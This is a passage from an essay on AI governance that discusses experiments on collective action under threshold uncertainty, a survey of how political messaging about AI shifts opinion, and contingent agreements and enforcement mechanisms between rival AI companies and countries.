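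Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a new technology refines an existing one and progress is predictable. Much of AI fits that description. If a company could use a tool to forecast exactly how much computing power would put it ahead of its rivals, it would lose some of the doubt that now makes it hesitate to cut corners.

### When certainty holds a group together

The best evidence that knowledge helps comes from a laboratory experiment in Magdeburg, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). In it, 400 students played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip a student bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group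 bought too few chips, each member lost about €15.

In half the groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips. In the other half, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 and that a spinning wheel would set it at the end. Some groups also didn't know the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

| What the group knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
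|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Only the threshold | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Only the loss | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The arithmetic explains the collapse. If the group needs 150 chips and nine students have bought 135, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer 5 cents, but it costs €1. The group gains €2 in total from each chip, so everyone wants somebody else to buy it.

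Knowing the threshold for disaster turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. It also made the students more likely to keep their pledges. Each pledged a number of chips before buying any, and 98% bought at least that many when they knew the threshold, while at least three-quarters bought fewer when they didn't.

However, the threshold has to be known very precisely. A later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Four in ten groups succeeded when the range was 145 to 155, and none did when it was 140 to 160, according to the summary in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

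Hurlstone and colleagues then tested something closer to a forecast. Groups of six played for ten rounds, and each group would lose most of its money unless its payments into a common fund reached a threshold. At first the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions, but narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not. If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 70% of the groups with the narrower warning would have reached it, compared with 30% of those with no warning. With only ten groups of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

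Forecasts of AI risk are far less precise than this, and nobody knows whether AI has a single threshold beyond which disaster follows. A forecast only somewhat better than today's guesses might help as little as the wide warning did.

The students also had easier disputes than AI leaders do. They all lost the same amount if they failed, so no forecast could reveal that some of them cared fifty times as much as others, as A does compared with B. No one won a prize for crossing the threshold first, either. News about a shared danger brings people together in that setting, but this is little evidence of how they would react to news that one of them is about to win.

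### Stories about AI and the people who hear them

Political talk about who gains and loses from a technology might divide people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read a statement in which an imaginary politician promised higher productivity and new jobs (optimistic), warned of job losses and worse conditions (pessimistic), or did both (balanced). A control group read nothing. Everyone could then sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, or none.

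The optimistic and balanced statements made people's choice of petition less extreme. Those who read the optimistic statement were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose the pessimistic petition, and those who read the balanced one were 3.4 points less likely to choose the optimistic petition. Among people willing to sign something, support for the balanced petition rose by about four points with the optimistic statement and six with the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on petitions, but it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

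This is mild evidence against the fear that discussing AI's effects will split the public. People stayed calm partly because they lost interest, since the optimistic and balanced statements also made them about three points less willing to sign anything. But some groups became more polarised, including people over 65 and those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

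The statements were stories without probabilities, and readers couldn't learn from them whether they personally would win or lose. Battiston and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty is one reason political parties have been slow to take sides on AI. A party can't easily court the losers before anyone knows who they are. If an accurate forecast showed that accountants will lose their jobs and electricians will prosper, a party could start by courting accountants.

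### Signing before the forecast arrives

If some forecasts make agreement harder, leaders could agree before seeing them. They could use a contingent agreement, whose terms depend on how a future event turns out. This suits people who disagree about the facts, because each side can accept terms it expects to work in its favour.

Suppose one company's chief executive thinks there is a 60% chance that AI agents will cause a cyberattack costing more than $10 billion by the end of next year. A rival company's chief executive puts the chance at 10%. They agree that if such an attack happens, both companies will stop training larger models for six months. If it doesn't, the first executive will stop campaigning for a compulsory waiting period before new models come into use.

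| | If the attack happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried executive | +10 | −5 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4 |
| Sceptical executive | −10 | +5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.5 |

Whatever happens, one side loses what the other gains, but both expect to gain because they give different odds. If a trusted tool persuaded them both before they signed that the chance was 40%, the sceptic would expect to lose 1 and would refuse. At 20%, the worried executive would refuse. Funders hope to produce agreement by bringing beliefs together, but in this case shared odds would remove the reason to sign.

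A contingent agreement is a bet, and at least one of the two leaders has misjudged the odds. Its advantage over an ordinary bet is that the policy follows the evidence. The companies pause if AI has proved dangerous and otherwise carry on, so neither leader has to win the argument beforehand. Leaders who already agree about the odds can still make such an agreement if it insures them both, as the farmers' agreement did.

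A bet or commitment that depends on a future event is hard to draft. The event has to come well before the feared catastrophe, because nobody can collect on a bet about extinction. An outsider also has to be able to judge whether it happened, and neither side can be able to conceal it. A company that would have to pause after an attack has a reason to hide the attack or blame human hackers.

The greatest difficulty is that one side will always regret signing. Once the attack has happened, the sceptic must carry out a pause that leaves it 10 worse off and gets nothing further in return. Signing early doesn't solve this. In the pollution treaty, the country that turns out to benefit least would gain 10.5 by leaving after it learned the truth, and the treaty survives only because leaving isn't allowed in the model. In February, Anthropic was able to drop its commitments to pause because nobody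 could enforce them.

Two companies could each deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they broke the deal. If each deposit were worth 12 and keeping the deal cost 10, each company would lose less by keeping it. They could also sign a contract and enforce it in court, if competition law allowed the deal.

Countries have no such court, so they need penalties they can impose on each other. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If losing that trade would hurt more than complying with the treaty, each country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. Advanced chips might serve the same purpose for AI if access depended on countries keeping their word. But America already withholds many of these chips from China, so it would first have to offer China access to some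 of them.

Forethought suggests that AI systems could help check compliance with a treaty by acting as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and that very reliable systems could enforce parts of the treaty. It also warns that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort one another with credible threats, or lock in decisions before anyone is wise enough to make them.

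A penalty won't deter a country that expects to have superintelligence before the penalty takes effect. If the terms of an AI agreement depend on whose forecast proves right, they therefore have to take effect early, while the side that was wrong still needs the other's chips, money or trade.
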